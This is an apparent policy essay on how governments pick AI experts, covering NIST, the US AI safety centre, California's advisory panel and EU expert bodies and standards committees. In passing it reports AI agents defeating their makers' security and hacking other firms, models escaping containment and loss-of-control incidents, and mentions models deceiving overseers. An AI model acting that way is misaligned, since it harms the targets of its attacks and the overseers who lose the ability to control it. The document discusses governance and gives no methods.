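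Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* contains claims of very different strength. Heather Vaughan, a committee spokesperson, said on the record that NIST told staff on 2 November it planned to make AI safety grants to two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. The plan was not mentioned at a public listening session on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

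The letter did not name either group. Two anonymous people, an AI researcher and a policy professional at a major technology company, told Politico that one of the groups was the RAND Corporation. Vaughan would not confirm or deny this. A footnote in the letter did cite a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of research that had not gone through academic peer review.

RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and its senior staff had contributed extensively to Biden's executive order. RAND did not answer Politico's questions about a partnership. NIST replied that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had made no decisions. It said it kept its scientific independence in all its work, but would not say whether it had told committee staff about RAND.

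The lawmakers' complaint about procedure would apply to any recipient. A public agency that plans to give out research money without a competition should expect questions, and RAND could have entered a competition and won. The complaint about quality is also fair, though it applies well beyond RAND. The lawmakers wrote in their letter that outside groups working on AI safety often "fail to provide evidence of their claims" and disagree on basic definitions. Much AI safety research does appear without peer review, but a government can make peer review a condition of a grant.

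The policy professional argued more broadly that the existential risk community "does not meet measurement science" because it used no benchmarks. This is boundary-work in Gieryn's sense, since it uses measurement to separate science from everything else. It described the field poorly even then, because safety researchers were already running experiments on models, but there was indeed no agreed way to measure the chance of a catastrophe. The speaker also worked for a company that might have to submit to tests NIST developed. Politico granted anonymity because of the topic's sensitivity, so readers cannot check how much the company stood to gain.

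Rumman Chowdhury, who sat on Britain's ethics board until that September, thought the letter showed that Congress was beginning to notice political perspectives "wrapped up in scientific language". She said these perspectives were meant to control how people define AI governance, based on what someone has decided is most important to measure. Her warning reasonably applies to any group that designs tests, including one that designs audits for bias.

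### Paul Christiano and the measurement scientists

The argument turned from grants to an appointment in March 2024, when VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the AI Safety Institute. Christiano had led alignment work at OpenAI, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and joined the board of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce.

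VentureBeat cited at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation" but did not say whether they worked at NIST. One of them said that officials had rushed Christiano through the hiring process without telling anyone. VentureBeat also reported that employees feared his association with effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity. It did not name anyone who had threatened to resign or give an example of research that his beliefs had distorted. Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano had not responded to its requests for comment by the time it published.

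The only expert it quoted by name, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, supported parts of both sides' arguments. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on weapons that the executive order required. He also sympathised with NIST's scientists, whose measurement research had always been methodical and well grounded but who now had to help evaluate "hypothetical risks from general purpose models". He hoped the secretary would reconsider the appointment if it drove out the agency's best scientists. But he also wrote on social media that hiring someone quickly was worth celebrating, because the order's deadlines demanded it.

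Kaushik's worry about method would have applied to anyone in the job, because the president had told NIST to assess dangers for which it had no established measurements. Rejecting Christiano would not have solved that problem. Someone who had spent years trying to test for those dangers might have been more useful than a distinguished expert on calibrating instruments. But a person whose career is based on the idea that AI could be catastrophic may be quick to interpret a test result as a warning. Publishing the methods and having other people repeat the tests is the usual protection against this, and it works regardless of the researcher's beliefs.

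On 16 April 2024 Raimondo went ahead and appointed Christiano head of AI safety, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. She also appointed Adam Russell, who directed an AI division at the University of Southern California, as chief vision officer; Mara Campbell as acting chief operating officer; Rob Reich of Stanford as senior adviser; and Mark Latonero as head of international engagement. Raimondo called them "the best in their fields", and Laurie Locascio, NIST's director, said they would help to establish the "measurement science" behind trustworthy AI. Neither statement mentioned effective altruism. Locascio's reference to measurement science placed the new staff within the tradition that critics had accused Christiano of threatening.

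Both disputes fit Jasanoff's account of how Americans argue over expert advice. Christiano's critics questioned his objectivity, the science committee demanded scientific merit, and NIST answered by affirming its independence. Nobody in these reports asked whether the institute's leaders represented the people AI affects, a question that Jasanoff's description of Germany would lead us to expect in a German dispute.

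### New names and a vacant director's post

In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, four months after Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its own institute. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). But he kept national security in the centre's remit, and said it would evaluate commercial AI systems and make sure they stayed secure.

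The new name used neither community's vocabulary. "Standards" was NIST's traditional work, and "innovation" was what the administration wanted from the industry. Lutnick's reference to censorship is odd, because a unit that tests for weapons risks has little to do with speech. It makes more sense as an attack on content moderation, which belongs to the AI ethics side of the field. One participant in the March 2024 discussion of AI safety had feared something similar, that conservatives would reject the bioweapons work along with "woke AI", although in this case the work survived and only the word "safety" was dropped.

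The centre then struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, then quickly replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Mitchell reported that the department changed its mind while Burns was still being onboarded. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* said that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk, citing the *Washington Post*, said he was removed once the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic. A Commerce official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

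Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a "supply chain risk". But Mitchell also noted a report that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company had given only about 40 organisations access. So the government did not want a former Anthropic employee running the tests, even though it apparently trusted the company's model with intelligence work.

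Burns and Christiano both came from the AI safety community, but the cases against them had little in common. Christiano's critics worried about a philosophy and about whether his work was scientific enough. If the reports about Burns are right, the White House objected to a former employer of his, with which it had fallen out, and not to his knowledge of the subject. Jasanoff's account fits this episode less well, because although Commerce said Fall would bring "scientific leadership", it did not publicly claim that Burns lacked it.

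Fall resigned in July after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Arvind Raman, NIST's director and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, would lead the centre in the meantime. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the vacancy came while the federal government was reconsidering how to oversee frontier models. The administration was asking companies to submit new models for voluntary review.

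The centre had meanwhile become much less able to speak publicly. On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered other agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and gave the head of the National Security Agency a say over who could see the results. A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the centre. After reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its evaluations, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the administration to let it publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He cited its public tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With those tests, the centre had warned American businesses about security flaws and shown that American models were ahead. The tests were boundary objects in the sense that Guston's workshop used, because a developer could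 use them to choose a model and a senator could use them to argue for American leadership.

Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a computer system could help criminals. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the work, and the House science committee had asked for such checks in 2023.

By November the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, said the centre received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and still had no permanent director. It had stopped publishing research. Two anonymous former officials said the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

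Critics feared that officials might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Britain's institute has also moved closer to the prime minister, but Downing Street published the institute's warning about the limits of safety methods. If the American centre reports privately to the White House and publishes nothing, it no longer answers separately to scientists and politicians, as a boundary organisation should.

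The latest name is an odd choice because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped make the word familiar as a warning about machines far more capable than people. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in general, and some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026) in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The administration adopted the safety community's term while the unit that tests for such dangers had no permanent leader.

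### California's four advisers

On 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which cited AI agents that had defeated their makers' security and hacked other companies, and attempts to make bioweapons with AI. The order gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to AI safety law, in consultation with national experts. All four proposals the agency had to consider were about frontier AI.

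Five days later Newsom named the experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) introduced them as follows:

- Jason Goldman, an early product leader at Google and Twitter, had been the first White House chief digital officer.
- Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins, works on AI alignment and on the design of legal and technical systems for governing AI.
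- Alondra Nelson, of the Institute for Advanced Study, had been acting director of the White House science office.
- Rob Reich, the Stanford professor whom Raimondo had appointed alongside Christiano, studies the governance of frontier technology.

Nelson's presence is the most revealing because she had criticised AI safety's technical agenda with Lazar and defended a broad definition of the field. Here she accepted a remit about shutting down dangerous models, and said that the order contained "exactly the right questions". She praised independent verification, auditing and mandatory transparency as ways to hold powerful actors accountable. An alignment researcher might support the same measures while prioritising a different harm, because they could reveal a model that deceives its overseers.

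Britain's Taskforce worked on a similar subject but chose AI researchers and intelligence officials. Newsom chose specialists in law, policy and institutions, perhaps because his order was mostly about who should check the companies and with what powers. But the order also covered whether the proposals were technically feasible, and none of the four biographies describes someone who builds or tests frontier models. The governor's office said the group would talk to leading technical researchers. The quality of those conversations mattered a good deal because a reliable off switch is partly an engineering problem.

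The agency's report appeared on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out the report's main recommendations, which went further than the order required.

| What the order asked the agency to consider | What the report recommended |
|---|---|
| Independent verifiers working inside the large AI laboratories | Independent testing throughout training, development and deployment |
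| Independent checks on the safety documents that companies file | The same, against baseline standards that the state sets for all AI companies |
| A "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works | Verified shutdown plans, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |
| Reporting of incidents in which people lose control of a model | Wider reporting of safety incidents |
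| No specific proposal | Power to cap AI systems that design their own successors |

The additions all concern control over powerful systems and the companies that make them. None of the announced recommendations deals with discrimination or surveillance at work. This suggests that a remit can limit what a panel recommends even when a member has long argued for a wider one. The state had also dealt with some ethical questions elsewhere. In March, Newsom had ordered officials to protect civil rights and privacy when they buy and use AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would probably call this compartmentalised coexistence, with the shared demand for independent checks as the one link between the compartments.

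The four advisers' influence on the report is hard to isolate. The agency wrote it after also consulting the state's emergency services office, and had little more than eight weeks to do so. Newsom had already proposed the kill switch and the independent verifiers in his order before he announced any of the advisers. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that in early December he was planning a further order to help agencies carry out new AI rules faster. He may have wanted experts to strengthen a policy he had already mostly chosen.

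### When a funding tie should count

A funding tie is a good reason to doubt an expert's advice when the funder would gain from a particular answer and the expert can give it. A director who owned shares in Anthropic and judged whether Anthropic's models were safe would have a conflict of interest. Selling the shares would remove the direct financial interest, which is why Ian Hogarth had to sell investments when he led the British Taskforce. A past salary is a weaker reason for doubt, although former employees may still have friends at the company or hope to return. A rule against appointing anyone who had ever worked at a leading AI company would also exclude many of the people who know how to test its models.

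Philanthropic money is harder to judge because the donor may only want to spread an idea. Open Philanthropy could influence policy even if RAND reached no false conclusions about bioweapons. If it paid for much more sincere research on bioweapons than on welfare algorithms, officials would find more experts on bioweapons. Any one of those experts might be right and deserve a place on a panel, but a panel made up entirely of them would overrepresent the donor's priorities. Officials could fix this by adding people with other sources of funding.

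Opponents sometimes cite an expert's ties to a funder or movement instead of addressing the expert's work. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, a partisan campaign report, presents the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute as part of a machine that disguises the intentions of Democratic donors. It puts Moskovitz in the same "funder class" as Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of FTX. Even if all its figures were correct, they would not show whether an AI model can help someone make a pathogen. Dismissing Christiano because effective altruists like his work, or a fairness researcher because a progressive foundation funds hers, also fails to address the work itself.

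One practical test of an objection is whether the objector would accept a remedy. Someone who would reject a candidate regardless of disclosure, recusal or outside review is no longer trying to protect the advice from a conflict of interest. The House science committee asked for open competition and scientific rigour, and NIST could have provided both without excluding RAND. An official worried about Burns could have asked him to stay out of decisions on Anthropic, though there are so few leading AI companies that he would have missed a large part of the director's job.

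## How the European Union sorts harms among expert groups

The European Union bars employees of AI companies from the panel that advises it on the most capable models. But when the European Commission, the EU's executive, set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018, about half of its 52 members came from industry.

In 2024 the EU passed the AI Act, which sorts AI harms into categories with different rules and advisers. If a model treats women worse than men, which experts examine it will depend partly on whether officials see a problem with one use of AI or a risk from the model as a whole.

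### One group for every harm

The Commission asked the High-Level Expert Group to write ethics guidelines and then to recommend policies and investments. Metzinger (2019), a German philosopher in the group, gave the European Parliament a breakdown of its members: 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Only four were philosophers. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, counts 26 members from industry because it includes lobbying associations. Membership changed slightly over time, and Breton (2022) told Parliament in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* that the final group of 50 still had 23 people from industry, but only six from civil society and four from public bodies.

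In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, defended this mix in her own name. She explained that the guidelines were meant to give developers practical guidance, so the group needed engineers, lawyers and the companies that would apply them voluntarily. It also had to adopt its documents by consensus where possible, which in her view stopped any one group from imposing its opinions. Consensus does stop one group from adding a sentence on its own, but it also lets a large bloc hold out against a sentence it dislikes, which helps whoever wants the weaker text.

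The group published its guidelines on 8 April 2019. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements, including "technical robustness and safety" and "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". A list of questions helps developers check each requirement. At this stage, one group was advising on both AI safety and AI ethics concerns in a single document.

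### How the red lines disappeared

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning specialist at the retailer Zalando, had the job of drafting "red lines", things that nobody should do with AI in Europe. Their list also combined the two fields' concerns, including autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control.

Metzinger described what happened next in a newspaper article, which a later mailing-list thread quotes at length (Beppe, 2022, *Articolo What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives*). The group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, formerly of Nokia, gently asked him whether they could remove the phrase "non-negotiable". Many industry representatives, and other members who wanted a "positive vision", then insisted on removing "red lines" too. By Metzinger's count, the group dropped three of the items. It weakened the rest and called them "critical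 concerns".

Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC also blamed industry, telling Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl would not comment to them. In her statement, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she called the result a breakthrough and praised the expert group's diversity.

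Another member, Stefano Quintarelli, replied to Metzinger two days after the guidelines came out. In a thread with the computer scientist Enrico Nardelli, he wrote that many of Metzinger's claims were false and offensive (Nardelli, 2019). He said that Metzinger had never raised these criticisms inside the group, and that any member could have refused to sign or written a dissenting opinion but nobody had done either, which Smuha confirms. Nardelli then asked whether the two phrases had been removed in the way Metzinger described, and Quintarelli did not deny it. He remembered the group discussing the matter for a few minutes with no recorded objection, though it had once spent two hours changing a "must" to a "should".

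Both men therefore acknowledge that the group removed the words, but they disagree about how much pressure this took. Metzinger's signature weakens his account a little, but people sign compromises they dislike, and he openly called this one the best document of its kind in the world. He exaggerated when he told Klöver and Fanta that no non-negotiable principles were left. The final text still includes absolute rights, such as human dignity, and an instruction that developers not proceed with a system if they can find no ethically acceptable trade-off. But it has no list of forbidden uses, so each company can decide for itself whether its product is ethically acceptable.

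Metzinger called the exercise "ethics-washing", meaning ethical debates held to delay or replace regulation. Christiane Woopen, chair of the Commission's standing ethics advisory group, had already written to the Commission's president in February 2019 about her "serious concerns" with its early work on AI ethics, according to Research Professional News' *Ethicist raises serious concerns about Commission approach to AI* (2019). Haggstrom, who had worked with Metzinger on text that the group did not use, was also disappointed (*The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, 2019).

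The charge fits the Commission better than the group. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, so the group could not have written anything else. In its second report, in June 2019, the group asked the Commission to explore binding rules on the critical concerns and to consider compulsory audits and advance oversight for AI that could seriously affect people's lives. The Commission's policy paper of February 2020 disappointed two of the group's ethicists, who wrote in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. Quintarelli, who disagreed with Metzinger about most other things, also said that politicians had adopted only a small part of the group's recommendations.

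Metzinger also had a professional interest, though he could still be right about the companies. He wanted the debate to continue at a "less biased and more professional (i.e., academic) level", and proposed spending 12.5 per cent of the planned investment on a European ethics hub and a network of universities. In Gieryn's terms he was seeking expansion, because his proposals would have moved authority and money from companies to his own profession.

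### A footnote on superintelligence

The group also cut a section on long-term risks, in which Metzinger and others had written about systems that might become independent of people, or conscious. Metzinger thought this very unlikely but did not want the group to ignore it. Klöver and Fanta report that two ethics specialists, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if the section stayed. Industry was not the main opponent in this case. Floridi, who also sat on the founding board of Britain's ethics centre, has argued that scenarios of runaway machine intelligence are "at best distracting and at worst irresponsible" (Floridi, *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*).

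Quintarelli recalled in 2022 that the group had two pages on superintelligence and conscious machines and did not know what to do with them. Almost all the members, he wrote, gave the subject as much credit as chemtrails, the conspiracy theory about aircraft vapour trails. Printing the pages would have made the subject respectable, but leaving it out would have exposed the group to the complaint that it had ignored humanity's future, so the members settled on a footnote. Quintarelli consulted his colleagues about its wording and got "science fiction" changed to "unrealistic".

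Smuha remembered more disagreement than that. She wrote that members debated artificial general intelligence until the last hour of their last meeting, and that most of them agreed that assessing long-term risks in general was important. The published footnote says that "some of us" took these possibilities seriously and that "many others" did not, which fits either account. Smuha also observed that members' positions on this question often did not depend on whether they came from industry, academia or civil society.

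The episode is a clear case of boundary-work by ethics specialists against what is now a central concern of AI safety. The group left out superintelligence because most members did not think it belonged in a serious document. Their remit did not force this decision. They included a paragraph on autonomous weapons because enough of them wanted it, even though defence was outside their mandate.

### Two categories in the AI Act

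The AI Act regulates some uses of AI as high-risk. Software that screens or ranks job applicants is one example, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). The main concern with such systems is their effect on people's rights, and certain organisations that use them must prepare a fundamental rights impact assessment.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission's AI Office supervises compliance with them. Officials look for systemic risk, which is large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most capable models. They first have to find out what a model can do, so people who know how to test models have an obvious claim to expertise. Model developers can also sign a Code of Practice, which has a chapter on safety and security and another on copyright.

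On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed two bodies to advise on all this.

| | Scientific Panel | Advisory Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | General-purpose models, especially systemic risk | The whole Act, including technical standards |
| Members | 60 individuals | 174 selected members and five permanent ones |
| Main rules for choosing them | Expertise and independence from AI providers; limits on members per country | Expertise in AI; a balance of commercial and non-commercial interests, and of small and large firms |
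| Work it can start itself | Formal alerts to the AI Office about systemic risk | An annual public report; it writes opinions when the Commission or the member states' AI Board asks |

In Jasanoff's comparison of countries, the Scientific Panel would be closest to the American reliance on knowledge, and the Forum to the German reliance on representation. Rights organisations can therefore join the Forum as such, but their staff could join the Scientific Panel only as individual experts.

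The Forum is also the weaker body. The panel can alert the AI Office to a danger without being asked, and the Office must then decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. The Forum can raise an unwelcome subject in its annual report, but the Office has no similar duty to respond.

### Who qualified for the Scientific Panel

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lists knowledge of "fundamental rights and equality, as appropriate" among the expertise to look for in panel members. Officials copied most of that criterion into the recruitment advertisement but left out the quoted phrase. They explained that they wanted expertise on general-purpose models because the rules on those models were about to apply.

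The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) listed eight areas of expertise, and applicants needed only one. The area on misuse and deployment covered discrimination and fundamental rights, alongside chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The area on evaluation included fundamental rights assessments. The other areas covered topics such as cyberattacks, model theft, deceptive behaviour and measuring computing power. A fairness researcher could apply, but the Commission could have covered all eight areas without appointing one.

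The Commission appears to have looked well beyond Brussels for members. Of the 60, 11 are nationals of countries outside the EU and its close partners in the European Economic Area, one short of the maximum the rules allow. These 11 include Yoshua Bengio, who also sat on the British Taskforce's board. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, as chair. According to the University of Cambridge, four other current or former members of the centre are on the panel. That is a lot for one research centre, but few places evaluate AI models, so a call for people who can do this work would be expected to draw many of them from those places.

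The European Commission describes the 60 members as "leading technical experts", most of them academics. This description is narrower than the call for experts, which also welcomed sociotechnical expertise. A list of names does not show how many members study discrimination.

The independence rule has changed far more since 2018. A member may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Under that rule, the Commission could not have appointed several of the old group's industry members. Former employees can serve, but applicants had to declare their jobs and research support from the previous five years, including money from non-profit bodies with an interest in the field. A grant from a foundation like Coefficient Giving would therefore be on the public record but would not disqualify the recipient. Panel members can also be paid for tasks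 that the AI Office requests, whereas Quintarelli and his colleagues were unpaid.

### What the panel has done so far

On 9 October 2026 the Commission called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel about incidents in which people had lost control of models. The members also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, and whether people can still monitor what models are doing. In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group had moved subjects like these into a footnote.

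After the meeting, the panel contributed questions for the AI Office to send to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to report every time a model had escaped containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Officials could use this advice immediately. An expert who knows how models escape is likely to ask a company better questions than a lawyer without that knowledge.

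At its second regular meeting, on 23 November, the panel discussed its first work in five areas:

- evaluations
- cyber risk
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control

Discrimination might come under "socio-technical risks", but that heading also covers manipulation. The panel's priorities closely match those of AI safety researchers. This may be because of how the panel's remit was framed, or because it met soon after real incidents, which any responsible adviser would have put first. The list may grow, since members can propose further topics to the AI Office.

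### The Forum's late start

Most complaints from rights organisations have been about the Advisory Forum. Applications closed in September 2025. By April 2026 the Commission had still not named the members, and ECNL (2026), a non-profit that works on civil society's legal freedoms, protested to the head of the AI Office with more than 35 organisations and researchers. ECNL points out in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) that, because of the delay, the Forum missed the preparation of guidelines on prohibited and high-risk AI. It also missed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. Member states' ambassadors confirmed a compromise text of the amendments on 13 May (Council of the European Union, 2026), less than three weeks before the Forum existed.

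The delay does not show that the Commission cared more about AI safety than about rights. Applications for the Scientific Panel closed in the same month, and the Commission appointed both bodies on the same day.

ECNL also objects that only 36 of the Forum's 174 selected members represent registered non-profits. That is 21 per cent, against 19 per cent for civil society in Metzinger's breakdown of the 2018 group. ECNL, which has a member on the Forum, treats the 36 as the seats of groups that promote rights and the public interest. This is a rough count, because a trade association can also be a non-profit, and a university lawyer who works on discrimination may be left out. The Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, and academics may count towards the non-commercial side. Still, with campaigners holding a fifth of the seats, the Forum will need fair voting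 rules to stop companies from dominating its opinions, and its members had not agreed any as of July 2026.

Some rights advocates want the EU to pay attention to powerful models as well. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), of AlgorithmWatch, wrote that they take long-term risks seriously, but objected to the outsized attention that "superintelligence" and artificial general intelligence receive when highly capable models already need urgent governance. Their objection is about framing, and it gives rights organisations a reason to want a say in the Scientific Panel's work.

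### Following one biased model

Suppose a general-purpose model gives lower marks to job applicants with foreign-sounding names. A software company builds a recruitment tool on it, and a city council buys the tool.

The AI Office supervises the model's developer, and the Scientific Panel can advise the Office on how to test the model. The recruitment tool is a high-risk system, so the problem also concerns the national market surveillance authority, which checks AI products on sale in its country. That authority can ask the Scientific Panel for help, but the AI Office first decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. The council may have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights. The Commission must consult the Advisory Forum when preparing requests to the standards committees that deal with such tools. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency has a permanent seat on the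 Forum (FRA, 2026), but neither the Forum nor the panel is responsible for hearing a rejected applicant's complaint.

On paper, discrimination gets more attention than loss of control because several bodies can act on it. But harm that is spread out is hard to detect. If 2,000 employers use tools built on the same model and each wrongly rejects five people a year, 10,000 people a year lose a job or an interview. A regulator that examines one employer's tool would find five doubtful rejections, which could easily be chance. Only someone looking at the model, or at many tools together, would see the pattern.

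The AI Office is best placed to do that, but it might not regard the bias as a systemic risk. One could argue that discrimination is not specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most capable models, since much simpler software also discriminates. But thousands of employers will choose a very capable model because of its abilities, so those abilities make its bias widespread. The Commission's own advertisement supports treating the bias as a systemic risk, because it lists discrimination among the systemic risks of general-purpose models. Still, if most of the panel's members accepted the first argument, they could block an alert, which needs the support of at least 31 of the 60 members.

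The Act's delayed timetable widens this gap. The AI Office and national authorities were due to begin enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, the rules on general-purpose models are the part of the Act most likely to cover the biased model, and the advisers on those rules have started with other dangers.

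Returning to a single expert group would probably not help. The 2018 group covered every harm, and its majority used that broad remit to dismiss the risks that now take up much of the Scientific Panel's time. Separate bodies at least guarantee that someone works on loss of control, whatever most ethicists or companies think of it. The present division also protects people from discrimination in a particular product, once the delayed duties apply, but it leaves no one clearly responsible for bias that runs through thousands of products.

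The rules already offer a modest remedy. If three members of the Scientific Panel ask, the chair can request a public hearing with outside groups, and the Commission must publish the conclusions. Three members who thought bias in general-purpose models was a systemic risk could use a hearing to bring in the Fundamental Rights Agency and the Forum's rights organisations without first persuading 28 colleagues.

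## How standards committees turn values into technical requirements

A company that sells recruitment software in the European Union will probably learn what the AI Act requires of it mainly from technical standards, which are documents in which a committee agrees how to make, test or manage something. Most standards are voluntary, but the EU gives some of them legal effect. The European Commission asks a recognised standards organisation for a "harmonised" standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. As the Commission explained to the European Ombudsman, the law then presumes that a company following the standard complies with the legal requirements the standard covers.

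Since 1985, EU legislators have set the essential requirements for product safety and left committees to work out the details. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, cites two academics who say the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. This means that discrimination now has to be handled by a system designed for questions such as how easily a toy catches fire.

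The Commission bars AI companies' employees from its Scientific Panel but wants them on standards committees. It told the Ombudsman that applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committees would exclude AI providers and deprive the committees of much-needed technical knowledge.

### How people get a seat

JTC 21, the European standards committee on AI, belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Experts write the drafts in working groups. The national bodies then open each draft to public comment and vote on it. A second, formal vote normally follows. Each national body settles its position in a "mirror committee" of its own members.

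The committees decide by consensus, which in standards work means that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial point. It does not require unanimity. Keeping up opposition takes time, because experts can do little to defend a comment if they miss the meeting where others settle it.

People usually get onto a standards committee by paying a membership fee to a national body and asking to join its delegation. A company with offices in several countries can do this in more than one of them. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who all voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Consultants can also take part without publicly naming their clients.

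EU law provides for four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers. They can join the discussions but cannot vote. According to the European Commission, the EU gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer body, ANEC, and €366,000 to the trade union confederation, ETUC. This has to cover their standards work on every subject, not just AI. Other participants usually pay their own travel and hotel bills. Someone from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents.

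Membership lists also overstate how many people do the work. An officer on one national AI committee said that about twenty people followed its work and at most five wrote the standards. A lack of money or time therefore rules out many candidates before anyone considers whether they work on fairness or loss of control.

### Three routes to an AI standard

The international committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, belongs to the two main global standards organisations. In early 2025 its chair was a vice-president of Huawei's research arm, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. Corporate Europe Observatory found no recent figures on its membership. A 2004 study of ISO standards in general found that industry and consultants made up half the participants and non-governmental organisations 3 per cent, but the study is too old to be strong evidence about AI. People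 who had worked on both committees described SC 42 as almost entirely Big Tech.

SC 42 also affects what Europe adopts. CEN and CENELEC have agreed to prioritise international standards that meet European legal requirements, and more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled international ones. A civil society group that wants to influence these standards early has to follow both committees, and the four EU-funded organisations have no automatic right to attend SC 42.

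JTC 21 is easier for such groups to enter, and some have important roles there. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk and quality management, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, took a different approach with its 7000 series of standards on ethics in technology. Individuals can join its working groups without a place in a national delegation, though they still need spare time or an employer willing to pay for their time. IEEE 7000 gives engineers a process for finding out what the people affected by a system value, ranking those values and turning them into design requirements. Other standards in the series deal with transparency and algorithmic bias. These standards address ethics directly rather than adding it to a product-safety rule. But following an IEEE standard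 does not give a company a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because only CEN, CENELEC and their telecommunications counterpart, ETSI, can produce harmonised standards.

### Two counts of the same committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish who sits on JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and added others whom posts or conference profiles placed on it. It found 143 people:

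| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The list is incomplete, since the Commission put the total at more than 200. Consultants looking for clients also have more to gain from advertising committee work than civil servants do. That is an obvious reason to suspect a bias in who reports their membership online, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw none.

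In its first reply, the European Commission (2025) accepted that industry was still in the majority and defended this as normal for highly technical work. Although it had no official statistics, it later gave the Ombudsman a different account, citing a JTC 21 questionnaire, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

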